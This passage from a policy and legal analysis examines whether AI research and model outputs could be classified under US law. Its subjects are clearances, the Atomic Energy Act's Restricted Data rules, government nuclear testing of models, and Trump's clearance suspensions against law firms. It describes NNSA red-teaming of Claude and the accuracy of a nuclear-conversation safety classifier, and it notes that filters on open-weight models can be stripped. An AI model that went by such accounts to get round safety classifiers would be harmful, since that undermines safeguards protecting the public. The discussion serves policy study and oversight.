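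| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Travel approval, reporting of relationships, review of publications, searches on leaving secure areas |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Clearance or an equivalent check, no remote work, travel limits, possibly housing on site |

At level 5, the lab would limit its most sensitive insights to people within a single national clearance system, such as cleared Americans, and would not routinely share them with foreign staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for "an equivalent verification process" in place of clearances but do not define it. Researchers would also normally work in only one compartment and might have to wait out a cooling-off period before moving to another.

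The report illustrates this with an invented lab. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data, needs to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on the data. In a lab without compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 3, someone on the recipe team writes her a summary that leaves out the techniques, and software logs the transfer. At level 5, Chen does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrative office, two researchers prepare a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on removable media under a two-person rule.

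These procedures would take a lot of time in a field where researchers constantly combine ideas from different areas. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about the burden but disagreed about whether the protection justified it. Those with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money. The levels are based on the judgment of 20 specialists, not on tests of which labs resisted which attacks.

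Secure buildings can take years to construct and accredit, and a company cannot grant a clearance, so labs might need the government's help to reach the top levels. The RAND reports describe what protection would take but do not specify which secrets deserve it. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, went further and proposed a national sprint toward level 5, with personnel security as one of its five areas of work, to give the government and industry the option of very strong security before they needed it.

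A lab could follow all of this advice without the government classifying any of its research. But to get its researchers cleared, it would have to accept classified work from the government, persuade an agency to run an equivalent check, or wait for Congress to change the rules.

### The AI security playbook

In 2025, Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on competition with China, and several colleagues from both parties introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act. The bill required the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft. That December, Congress included a version of this requirement in the intelligence legislation it passed with the annual defense act.

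The bill called for the NSA to identify weaknesses at leading AI developers and the information that would most help a rival catch up, including insights into how to train models. The NSA was also to identify which levels of security would need substantial government involvement. For those levels, it was to describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government environment, including how the project would limit insider threats through staff vetting, the process for deciding on clearances, and other measures.

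The clearance language therefore concerned planning for a project that might never exist. It did not let the NSA clear a lab's staff, exclude anyone from a lab or classify a lab's research. The enacted provision likewise calls for guidance and gives the agency no power over the companies. The bill did allow the NSA to keep detailed methods and intelligence assessments classified while giving companies a general version they could read. A lab that wanted the detailed version would need cleared staff.

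### Andreessen's account of the Biden officials

In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, the investor Marc Andreessen said Biden administration officials had told him earlier that year that they could classify the mathematics behind AI if they decided it was necessary. According to Andreessen, the officials said the government had done the same to whole areas of physics during the Cold War, taking them out of the research community.

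Andreessen had a large financial interest in AI companies and had already endorsed Donald Trump when he gave this account of a private conversation. It covers only what officials said they might do. He opposed secrecy, but he also assumed, in a passage that Aschenbrenner quotes, that all the leading American labs were "fully penetrated" by China.

The comparison with physics is only partly right. Officials did use the Atomic Energy Act to stop four companies' centrifuge research and to delay KMS Fusion, and scientists could not publish freely on those subjects. But Congress limited that act to nuclear weapons, nuclear material and nuclear energy, and most of physics stayed open. No comparable law covers AI. The presidential classification order does not cover research that a lab pays for itself, so Biden's officials would have needed the labs' agreement or a new law to do what Andreessen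 described.

### Whether Congress could pass a born-secret law for AI

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines whether courts would uphold such a law. Alex Mark, who did the legal analysis, was a fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both groups are concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and the paper calls classification of AI research a sound policy, which makes its doubts about the legal case more persuasive.

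Mark and Scher first conclude that no agency can classify AI research under existing law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court relied on the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject a federal plan to shift power generation away from coal. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Rules on who may know how to train an AI model would surely count as a major question.

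A president might try to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put defense orders ahead of other business and demand information from companies. President Biden's 2023 AI order used it to require AI developers to provide information, and nobody challenged the order in court before Trump revoked it. But the Act is meant to secure supplies for national defense. Its section on hoarding covers scarce materials, and model weights are easy to copy. Mark and Scher think the Act would not support classifying research or blocking the release of a model.

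If Congress passed a clear law, the First Amendment would be the main obstacle. Courts have disagreed about how far it protects software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, challenged the arms export rules that required a license before he could publish it. A federal trial court sided with him in 1996 and an appeals court in 1999, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The case ended before it reached the Supreme Court, so it set no binding precedent.

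Mark and Scher infer that the Constitution probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but probably not weights, which are machine instructions that nobody reads number by number. They expect strong protection for university research and perhaps weaker protection for company research. On this view, a law that classified only weights would have a much better chance in court than one that classified methods. But weights are also easier to secure than methods, so labs have less need of a law to protect them.

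Mark and Scher call a government ban on publishing AI research a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In the *Progressive* case, the government could point to a weapon whose effects were well known. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that AI had not yet demonstrated comparable destruction, and they knew of no clear precedent for a restraint based on a speculative danger, even one to human survival.

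The test is still hard to meet. Officials themselves said in December 2026 that the danger AI companies' discoveries posed to encryption was not immediate and widespread. A court that applied the word "immediate" strictly could refuse an injunction because of that statement alone. The government would do better with a narrow law covering, for example, instructions for making a pathogen, because it could show a judge exactly what a reader might do with them.

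Congress could punish disclosure afterwards instead of relying on injunctions, but courts would still closely scrutinize a criminal ban on discussing a scientific subject. Prosecutors also dislike such cases because a public trial can reveal more secrets than the original leak. Mark and Scher found that even people who leak atomic secrets usually face charges under the Espionage Act rather than the Atomic Energy Act. One example is Ben-Ami Kadish, whom prosecutors charged in 2008 with passing about 150 documents, some containing Restricted Data, to an Israeli agent.

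Mark and Scher think that a licensing system for powerful models would be easier to defend than secret research. Courts can uphold a licensing system that restricts speech if its standards are clear, its decisions are prompt, a court can review them and the government must justify each refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The government could use the same reasoning against a company planning to release a model that could help build biological weapons.

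A law requiring researchers to hold clearances would fit this framework badly. Requiring official approval before someone can work on a subject and discuss it with colleagues looks much like requiring a license to speak. But courts seldom review clearance denials, and judges justify this mainly by the president's power over the government's own secrets. A lab could argue that this justification does not apply to ideas the government neither paid for nor owned. No court has decided the question, and this could be a researcher's strongest argument against such a law.

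Due process would probably cause fewer problems. The federal government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's liberty or property, which usually means notice, a hearing and a neutral decision maker. Courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the burden on the government, and they allow officials to act first in emergencies, as when health inspectors seize spoiled food. Mark and Scher think Congress could borrow procedures from the Atomic Energy Act. A born-secret rule gives no notice, though, because information becomes secret before any official has looked at it, so a researcher could reasonably object that they had no way to know it was secret.

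Mark and Scher discuss compensation only to note that a company that had invested in a model might be entitled to payment if the government blocked its release. In the 1960s, the same concern helped persuade the Atomic Energy Commission's staff to reject a ban on private sharing of centrifuge data, though the sums were much smaller than those for frontier AI.

An AI law would also need constant updating. The definition of Restricted Data has hardly changed since 1946 because the basic facts about nuclear material are the same, but a list of sensitive AI methods could go out of date within months. Under ordinary procedures, a significant rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days or more in public comment, and another 90 days in review. Separate approval to collect information from companies can take more than 200 days. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency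 from most of this, which would speed up rulemaking but remove the main opportunity for labs and scientists to object before a rule takes effect.

The labs might not sue over limits on publication, because they have mostly stopped publishing their best methods and a law that made those methods secret would also keep them from competitors. University researchers, developers who release their model weights, and journalists would have more reason to challenge it. A lab would be more likely to object if the law restricted which of its employees could continue working.

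### Conversation, citizenship and delay

Clearances are also a poor fit for the way AI knowledge spreads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable insights are conceptually simple, such as the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design most current language models use. Experts at their workshop said such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Employees cannot unlearn it when they change jobs. A rival who hears it needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use it, but no equivalent of enriched uranium, which has always limited what a country can do with a nuclear weapon design.

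A clearance does not guarantee that its holder will keep secrets either. Mark and Scher cite Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had passed the government's vetting and leaked Top Secret documents about the war in Ukraine, which spread through Discord chat rooms in early 2023. They conclude that the internet would make secrecy in AI research even harder to enforce, since people can share methods from a personal computer and often test them on one too.

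Staffing is the largest practical problem with classifying AI research. Clearances generally require US citizenship, and by a 2023 count, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. A law that suddenly classified a lab's core methods could bar many of its best researchers from their own work.

The figure overstates the number of people who would be ineligible, because it includes immigrants who have since become citizens and Americans who studied abroad. It also describes leading researchers across the country, not the staff of any one lab. But a naturalized citizen with parents in China may still have trouble getting a clearance.

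Shutting out foreign researchers could also help the countries the law was meant to keep behind. Researchers who lost access would still know what they had already learned, and might go home or join a foreign lab. Aschenbrenner reported hearing from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed offers of senior jobs to nearly everyone on the author list of Google's Gemini paper. A strict citizenship rule would make such offers more attractive.

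Clearances also take months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computing power needed for a given result halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, it would halve while a researcher waited eight months to return to work. Temporary access would shorten the wait, but agencies can withdraw it without an appeal, so a lab that relied on it would be more exposed to official pressure.

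### Vetting without clearances

Supporters of stronger security have answers to some of these objections. Aschenbrenner thought thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets, but probably only dozens needed to know the details of any particular breakthrough. A lab could vet and monitor those people closely and leave everyone else alone. He also pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their methods secret without clearances or state secrecy, even though an employee could give away a profitable strategy in an hour's conversation.

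This answer works better for a single breakthrough than for a whole research program, because a lab may have many important methods in development and the people who combine them need to know about several. But it would greatly reduce the citizenship problem, because a lab could staff a few sensitive projects with people who could pass a strict check and keep its other researchers on other work.

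RAND's scheme grades staff vetting by the threat a lab expects. A lab that wants to stop criminals and disgruntled insiders screens new employees in sensitive jobs, using commercial or government services. One that expects attacks by foreign intelligence agencies also requires travel approval and asks staff to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Clearances or their equivalent appear only at level 5, for specific insights. A lab can introduce all the earlier measures under ordinary employment contracts, and none of them requires citizenship.

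*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) considers how the government could support security at AI labs. It reviews seven sets of American security rules, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlines four approaches for AI. Congress could impose security standards on high-risk developers, with inspections and penalties. Agencies could buy AI only from developers that met a standard. The industry could certify its own members. Or the government could cooperate with labs that wanted help, for instance by sharing intelligence and opening its staff vetting programs to more labs.

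None of the four approaches depends on classifying research. Mitch and colleagues rate mandatory standards as the most secure and the most burdensome for companies, while voluntary cooperation places little burden on labs but protects only those that take part. A lab worried about government control might still prefer mandatory standards in one respect, because published rules would apply to every lab alike and a company could dispute a penalty in court, whereas an official who refuses someone a clearance seldom has to defend the decision to a judge.

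Help with vetting, which the government took up in a June 2026 memorandum, would also give officials some influence over hiring. If an agency checks an applicant and reports a concern, a lab will probably hesitate to hire that person, even if the lab makes the final decision. The applicant may never learn what the concern was. A researcher who passed the check would still need a clearance to read the classified warnings about foreign spies that the labs say they want.

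## Nuclear secrets in AI models, 2023 to 2026

The government cannot classify most of what a frontier lab discovers with its own money, and Congress has not passed a law to change that. Nuclear weapons data are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act makes them secret no matter who produces them. If a chatbot gave a user a workable bomb design, the answer might be a government secret as soon as the chatbot generated it.

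In 2023 Anthropic warned that frontier models might pose real risks within two or three years, in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In October 2024 it wrote that it was now "substantially closer to such risks". Zhang and Henderson of Princeton University quote this statement in an essay arguing that the Act may already apply to AI models.

### Whether a model's answer could break the law

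Zhang and Henderson think a model that gives a user instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, and they see a high chance of liability even if the model compiled the instructions from public sources. If the Energy Secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected that a model was revealing nuclear secrets, either could subpoena the developer to evaluate the model's answers.

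Read literally, the definition of Restricted Data would include a chatbot's explanation of how a centrifuge works, since that concerns the production of nuclear material. The Energy Department's own rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are narrower. The department's classification director can classify new information only if the director expects its release to cause undue risk to the common defense and security. The director must also consider whether experts already know it so widely that classifying it would damage the credibility of the classification system. If significant doubt remains, the information stays unclassified.

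The rules presume that general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material are unclassified, and that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps of production are classified. A model can therefore teach a student the principle of a centrifuge, but giving engineering details of the hardest steps could disclose classified information. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is treated as Restricted Data until the director decides its status.

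The requirement for a personal decision by the Energy Secretary or the deputy would give a lab some protection if its model produced a new invention, as Silex Systems did with laser enrichment. The department must also publish a notice of any such decision, though the notice need not describe the information. The requirement may give no protection if the model reproduces a fact that the government already classifies. The rules define information as the facts themselves, separate from the document or file that contains them, so officials could argue that the secret already belonged to the government and had only appeared in a new place.

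The U.S. Code's criminal provision, *Communication of Restricted Data*, applies to anyone who has access to or control over information incorporating Restricted Data and "communicates, transmits, or discloses" it to another person. A model cannot be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to show that the company did one of these things. When a lab runs a model on its own servers and sends the answer to a user's screen, "transmits" seems to fit. The company could fairly reply that nobody there chose the words or knew what they were, but that bears more on what the company believed than on what it did.

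The Act's maximum penalty is life imprisonment under its higher intent standard and ten years under the lower one, "reason to believe". No one thinks the labs want to help foreign bomb makers, so a case would depend on the lower standard. Zhang and Henderson think a court could infer a lab's belief from the danger of the model's answer, especially if the lab had publicly predicted the risk. The judge in the *Progressive* case seems to have made the same kind of inference about the publisher.

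This is the weakest step in the argument. The Code requires reason to believe that the data "will be" used for harm or advantage, and a general warning about future models is weak evidence that one answer to one user will be used that way. The magazine's editors had also read the article they meant to publish, whereas a lab's staff have read almost none of what its models write.

The government's legal position is much stronger once a lab has been warned. If official testers reported that a model gave away a weapons secret, and the company kept selling access without changing anything, it could hardly claim it had no reason to expect harm. A lab that never tested its models for nuclear knowledge would have a better defense than one that did, which gives labs an unfortunate incentive not to test.

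Receiving Restricted Data is a crime only if the recipient intends to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, although Zhang and Henderson's summary gives the lower standard for this offense too. A curious user who came across a secret would therefore commit no crime by reading it.

Government contractors face a stricter rule on disclosure. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*, current and former contractors and their employees commit an offense if they knowingly pass Restricted Data to someone they have reason to believe is unauthorized, whether or not they expect any harm. The maximum penalty is a $12,500 fine, which is trivial for a lab. But the provision covers contractors of any federal agency, so it could apply to a lab that sells the government a chatbot for office work. A knowing violation would also count against a company seeking a facility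 clearance.

### Recombined and leaked facts

Language models are good at gathering scattered facts, so it matters whether a collection of public facts can itself be secret. The *Progressive* case left this open, but the department's rules adopt the government's view that it can. A person trained to classify documents may mark a statement as secret if it combines unclassified facts in a way that reveals something classified. Officials may also classify a large set of unclassified items if its selection, arrangement or completeness adds enough value.

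A court might find that these rules misread the Act, since judges no longer defer to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws. The rules also allow a lab's main defense, that its result is already widely known, because the director must consider this before classifying anything new.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, Restricted Data published without permission do not automatically lose their classification, so the web pages that a lab collects for training may include some. The rules forbid people with access to Restricted Data from confirming whether such a page is accurate or classified. A lab that wanted to delete every nuclear secret from its training data therefore could not simply ask a weapons scientist which pages to remove.

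The First Amendment question from 1979 also remains unresolved. Courts have upheld several restrictions on software based on what it does rather than what it expresses. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona upheld an engineer's indictment for illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, over the objection that code is speech. But a chatbot's answer in plain English is much more like Morland's article than like a simulation program, so a judge might well apply the stricter test for stopping publication.

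### Open weights and filters

Some developers publish their model weights so that anyone can download and run the model. If outsiders can extract nuclear secrets from such weights, Zhang and Henderson think the model may have been "born secret" from the moment it learned them in training. They acknowledge that this might apply only to the weights that hold the information. If the developer can prevent the model from revealing the secrets, perhaps only its outputs would be secret.

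The Energy Department's rules apply to any person or company that generates material, including electronic data in any form, that might contain Restricted Data. Anyone who intends to release such material to the public must first submit it to the department for review, and must meanwhile protect it at the highest classification level it might warrant. Read literally, the rules would require a company that suspected its open model contained weapons data to submit the weights before publishing them.

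Whether a model's weights contain a secret may depend on how the model can produce it. A model might have memorized a leaked document, in which case the weights hold the secret much as a compressed archive would. Or it might have learned only ordinary physics, but well enough to work out the secret when a user asks. When Phillips designed his bomb as a student in 1976, the government classified his paper but made no claim on what he knew. By that analogy, if a model can only derive the secret, only its answers would be secret, not its weights.

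Officials could reply that a model, unlike a student, can be copied, and anyone with the weights can repeat the derivation as often as they like. But this argument has no obvious limit. As models improve, every strong one might be able to derive some weapons secret, and the Act would then cover the whole industry. A court would probably want clearer authorization from Congress before accepting that. Zhang and Henderson treat AI systems that could reconstruct nuclear secrets through their own research as an unsettled case.

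For a closed model, which customers can use only through the company's servers, a filter that blocks dangerous answers greatly reduces the risk of illegally communicating Restricted Data. The filter does less to settle whether the weights are classified, because it does not change them, and the Code of Federal Regulations defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals" classified information. On a strict reading, engineers who worked with the unfiltered model would be handling Restricted Data without clearances, and so would the company that rented out the servers. Applying this reading would bar most of a lab's staff from working on its main product, and officials do not appear to have applied it to any lab's model.

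Filters also fail sometimes, and a lab that measures its filter's failure rate learns how likely a leak is. Filters offer almost no protection for open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them. Zhang and Henderson consider open models the more urgent problem for this reason, and because a developer cannot recall a file once others have copied it.

Federal policy has been moving the other way. In August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for reviewing new models, which apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The Atomic Energy Act has no such exemption, so a developer could fall outside the voluntary review and still need the Energy Department to check its weights.

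The Act might also prevent states from regulating nuclear risks from AI models. A 2024 California bill, which the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable if their models helped cause mass casualties, including with nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson point out that the Act already covers much of the nuclear risk and has no clause preserving state law, so courts might hold that only the federal government can regulate it. They want officials to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises nuclear secrecy questions. They argue that private conversations with the government may work for a few big labs, but smaller developers will need a formal process.

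### How the government tests models for nuclear knowledge

While the legal questions remain unsettled, some labs have voluntarily let the government look for nuclear secrets in their models. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that the company placed a version of its Claude model in a Top Secret environment so that the agency could test it. She says in Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* that the NNSA has since tested successive models in its own secure cloud and given the company feedback.

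In October 2024, a national security memorandum from President Biden made this kind of testing a government program. It called for systems that could run classified and unclassified tests of AI models for nuclear risks, including tests that use Restricted Data. It also called for legal and technical arrangements to move both open-weight and proprietary models quickly into government facilities.

A lab outside such a program can only partly assess its models' nuclear risks. OpenAI used no classified information or Restricted Data when it evaluated its o1 model for nuclear and radiological risks, and it acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in building a weapon. It concluded from unclassified tests that the released version could not meaningfully help anyone build one, but said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Energy Department's involvement. The department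 is also an OpenAI customer. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would use OpenAI's models for work that includes reducing the risk of nuclear war.

By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow tests in classified environments. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the office had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and the labs also supply versions with weaker safeguards. The evaluations cover national security risks in general, so the total does not show how many involved nuclear questions.

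### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts worrying nuclear conversations with Claude from harmless ones. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff first spent a year red-teaming Claude, or trying to draw dangerous answers out of it. They then wrote a list of indicators that distinguish questions about developing weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff, who turned it into the classifier.

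The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial conversations. The NNSA supplied example prompts, Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labeled them correctly. They repeated the process to improve the classifier.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it looks, because the test probably included fewer than a hundred harmless prompts. Every error was a missed weapons query, so error rates of 5.2 percent on those queries and 3.8 percent overall imply that they made up about 73 percent of the prompts, and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning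 AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless conversations would have roughly a 40 percent chance of raising no false alarms in a test of that size.

That matters because real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and would-be bomb makers are surely rarer, so even a low error rate could mean that most flagged conversations were innocent. When Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real traffic, it wrongly flagged some discussions of news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught the company's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

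The classifier detects signs that a conversation concerns weapons development. This can reduce the risk that a lab discloses a secret, and it gives the lab evidence of good faith. But an innocent question could still draw out a secret, and only someone with access to the classified facts can tell whether a particular answer contains Restricted Data.

### Findings that most of a lab cannot read

Anthropic called the gap between a national security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project, harder than the engineering. Little is public about who works between the two. NNSA staff did the classified testing, Anthropic received feedback, and its policy and safeguards teams could read the list of indicators. Neither Anthropic's account nor Favaro's statement specifies who receives the feedback, how many recipients hold clearances for atomic secrets, or whether the feedback has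 ever delayed a model. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) adds only that the partnership was looking for ways to use Claude safely in top secret environments.

The rest is inference from the rules. Suppose NNSA testers found that an unreleased model correctly described a secret step in weapon design. Their record of the answer would be Restricted Data, and so would any test question that revealed what they were looking for. At the lab, only people with the right clearance and a need to know could read the report. They might be able to tell the training team to make the model refuse a broad area of physics, but not which sentence was the problem. The team could not repeat the test, so it would have to send back a changed model and ask whether the problem was fixed. A chief executive without the clearance would have to decide on a major launch knowing little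 more than that a colleague said something was wrong.

The lab would also have trouble disputing the finding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the formal challenge procedure is for people with access to Restricted Data. The agency has 60 days to give a first response, and if it misses that deadline, the challenger may have to wait 180 days before appealing. Other people may propose that the department declassify something, but they have to describe information they may never have seen. The rules forbid officials to use classification to restrain competition or hide a mistake, but uncleared executives would struggle to tell whether that had happened.

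In the published accounts, the NNSA tests and advises, and the lab decides what to release. A lab could end the cooperation after a bad finding, but it would still know about the finding, which would then be the best evidence that it had reason to expect harm. The government could also use the finding to seek a court injunction. So even voluntary testing could give officials something close to a veto over a model that revealed a weapons secret.

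This power is probably modest in practice for closed models, because a lab can usually add a filter and keep selling the model. Blocking too many nuclear questions does the lab little harm beyond frustrating some engineering students. A developer of open weights can't rely on a filter, so it would have to retrain the model until the government's testers were satisfied, or not publish it.

### Why cyber and biological findings fall outside the Act

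The Act covers only nuclear subjects, so none of this applies to a model that explains how to make a deadly virus more contagious or how to break into a bank or a power grid. The department's rules also presume that biology, medicine, chemistry and mathematics are unclassified.

Officials can still classify tests that they write or run themselves, such as the cyber benchmark they developed under Trump's June 2026 order. But a lab can write its own biology test, show the results to any employee and publish them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports such results. Its summary lists evaluations covering chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and misalignment, but not nuclear weapons. Outside scientists can dispute the biological results in ways they cannot dispute the NNSA's.

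Export rules cover some other technical information. An article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably already produce controlled information, such as code for a missile guidance system, for users in restricted countries. The rules limit which foreigners may receive this information, but they do not restrict access for the lab's American staff. A hacking discovery would be Restricted Data only if it concerned a nuclear subject, such as a flaw that would let someone sabotage an American nuclear weapon.

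## Clearances withdrawn to punish firms, 2025 to 2026

Officials could cut a lab off from the results of classified tests on its models by withdrawing the clearances of the few employees who may read them. In 2025 President Trump suspended the clearances of everyone at several private companies, all of them law firms except for one cybersecurity company. His stated reasons mostly concerned the companies' clients, employees and politics. Most of the orders also contained other penalties, so comparing the cases helps to separate the harm from losing clearances from the harm from those penalties.

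### The orders against the law firms

Trump issued the first full order, *Executive Order 14230* (Trump, 2025), on March 6, 2025. It targeted Perkins Coie, a firm of about 2,500 people that had represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. Trump accused the firm of racial discrimination in employment and of "dishonest and dangerous activity", notably hiring the research company Fusion GPS, which produced a dossier on his alleged ties to Russia. He concluded that the firm should not have access to the nation's secrets or benefit from federal money.

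The clearance clause required agencies to suspend all active clearances held by anyone at Perkins Coie while officials reviewed whether the clearances were consistent with "the national interest". Another clause ended government services to the firm, including the use of secure rooms for classified material.

The remaining penalties did not involve classified information. Agencies had to make their contractors disclose any business they did with Perkins Coie, even business unrelated to a government contract, and to end contracts for which the firm had been hired. They also had to limit the firm's access to federal buildings and officials, and could not hire its employees without a waiver. Another clause directed civil rights officials to investigate the hiring practices of large law firms.

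Over the next five weeks Trump issued similar orders against Paul Weiss, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. In several of the orders he criticized individual lawyers. According to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*, he mentioned in the Jenner & Block order that the firm had been "thrilled" to rehire Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor on Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Mueller had worked at WilmerHale. In a separate memorandum, Trump suspended clearances at Covington & Burling, which represented Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted him.

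### What Perkins Coie lost

Perkins Coie had about 24 employees with active clearances, roughly one in a hundred. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Beryl Howell (2025) wrote that about a dozen had them from earlier military or public service, and that two were reservists who needed them for their military duties. Others had received clearances to represent particular clients. None of the cleared employees had worked on the Fusion GPS matter. The government's lawyer nevertheless confirmed that the suspension covered every employee, regardless of their job or why they had a clearance.

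Perkins Coie began losing clients on the day Trump signed the order. One that had seven open matters with the firm stopped using it for litigation before a federal agency. Another, which had paid the firm more than $1 million in fees, hired new lawyers after an official refused to let the firm attend a meeting. A government contractor that had used the firm for 35 years moved two pending matters elsewhere. A client since 2018 withdrew all its work, as did a coalition of four others.

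The contracting and access clauses explain these losses much better than the clearance clause does. The firm's 15 largest clients, which provided almost a quarter of its revenue, all held or competed for federal contracts. The order made them choose between the firm and their government business. Howell's account of the losses does not suggest that any client left because a lawyer could no longer read classified documents.

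Perkins Coie's legal strategy also suggests that the firm could wait for relief from the clearance clause. When it sued on March 11, it asked for an emergency order against Trump's findings, the contracting clause and the access and hiring clause, but not the clearance clause. Howell granted the request the next day, but the clearance clause remained unblocked until her final ruling on May 2. The firm may have left it out because *Lee v. Garland*, a 2024 decision that barred courts in Washington from hearing challenges over individual clearances, made it the hardest clause to attack.

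### The firms that settled

Paul Weiss made a deal instead of suing. Trump rescinded the order against it after the firm pledged $40 million of free legal work for causes his administration supported, among other concessions, according to CBS News' *DOJ asks appeals court to restore Trump's executive orders targeting law firms*. Other firms settled before Trump had issued any order against them. By November 2026, ten firms had promised a total of roughly $1 billion of free work, according to CBS News' *Law firm that reached deal with Trump has provided nearly $12 million*.

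That month, a lawyer for Kirkland & Ellis clarified the terms of the firm's deal in answers to three Democrats in Congress. Kirkland had pledged $125 million. It had done $11.8 million of free work for federal bodies, including the Commerce and Defense Departments, and on a $550 billion investment agreement with Japan. It had spent another $18.7 million on other causes that Trump had named, such as support for veterans. The two amounts total about a quarter of the pledge.

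Kirkland said that it could refuse any request, that it had refused several, including work on renaming the Kennedy Center and on the census, and that the administration had never threatened it for refusing. This makes the deal look milder than the headline figure suggests, but the account is the firm's own, and the other nine firms may have agreed to different terms. Howell doubted that settling would protect a firm for long, because the published terms seemed to her only to postpone the threat of an order. More evidence may come out. *White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals* (Knezevich, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington ordered the White House in November 2026 to hand over records about the orders and the deals.

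### Whether judges could review the clearance clause

All four firms that sued won, and the judges struck down every section of the orders. John Bates ruled for Jenner & Block on May 23, 2025, Richard Leon for WilmerHale on May 27, and Loren AliKhan for Susman Godfrey on June 27. At the emergency stage, Leon had blocked other penalties but left WilmerHale's clearance suspension in place. His final ruling struck down the suspension too. Each judge had to reject the government's argument that *Lee* barred courts from reviewing clearance decisions.

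Howell thought the government "overreads" *Lee*. That case concerned a decision about one FBI employee, but Trump had announced a policy for everyone at a company, without any individual assessments. Howell could therefore decide whether Trump had acted from a forbidden motive without deciding whether any of the 24 employees was trustworthy. She relied on earlier rulings that courts may examine the methods officials use in clearance decisions, and on others suggesting that courts may examine a general policy of discrimination.

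Howell also noted that the clearance clause referred to "the national interest", not to national security. The government's lawyer could not define the phrase, which apparently covered disagreements about diversity programs. Howell thought that if this phrase alone could bar judicial review, presidential power would expand enormously.

On the merits, Howell applied the ordinary test for retaliation against speech, which asks whether officials acted to punish the speech and whether they would have taken the same action anyway for other reasons. The motive was easy to find, because Trump had described the firm's conduct at the televised signing as "weaponization against a political opponent". Howell found that the order punished the firm for its clients and its own views, in violation of the First Amendment, and that it also violated due process, equal protection and the right to counsel.

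Her reasoning on clearances is persuasive for an order like this one, but it protects the next target less than the result suggests. A president could write "national security" where Trump wrote "the national interest", and could have officials produce a short file on each employee before acting. The distinction between an individual decision and a general policy also fits poorly with the constitutional basis of *Lee*, which is that the president holds the power over secrets. If judges must defer to a security officer who exercises that power on the president's behalf, the government can reasonably argue that they should defer at least as much when the president exercises it himself.

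### The appeals

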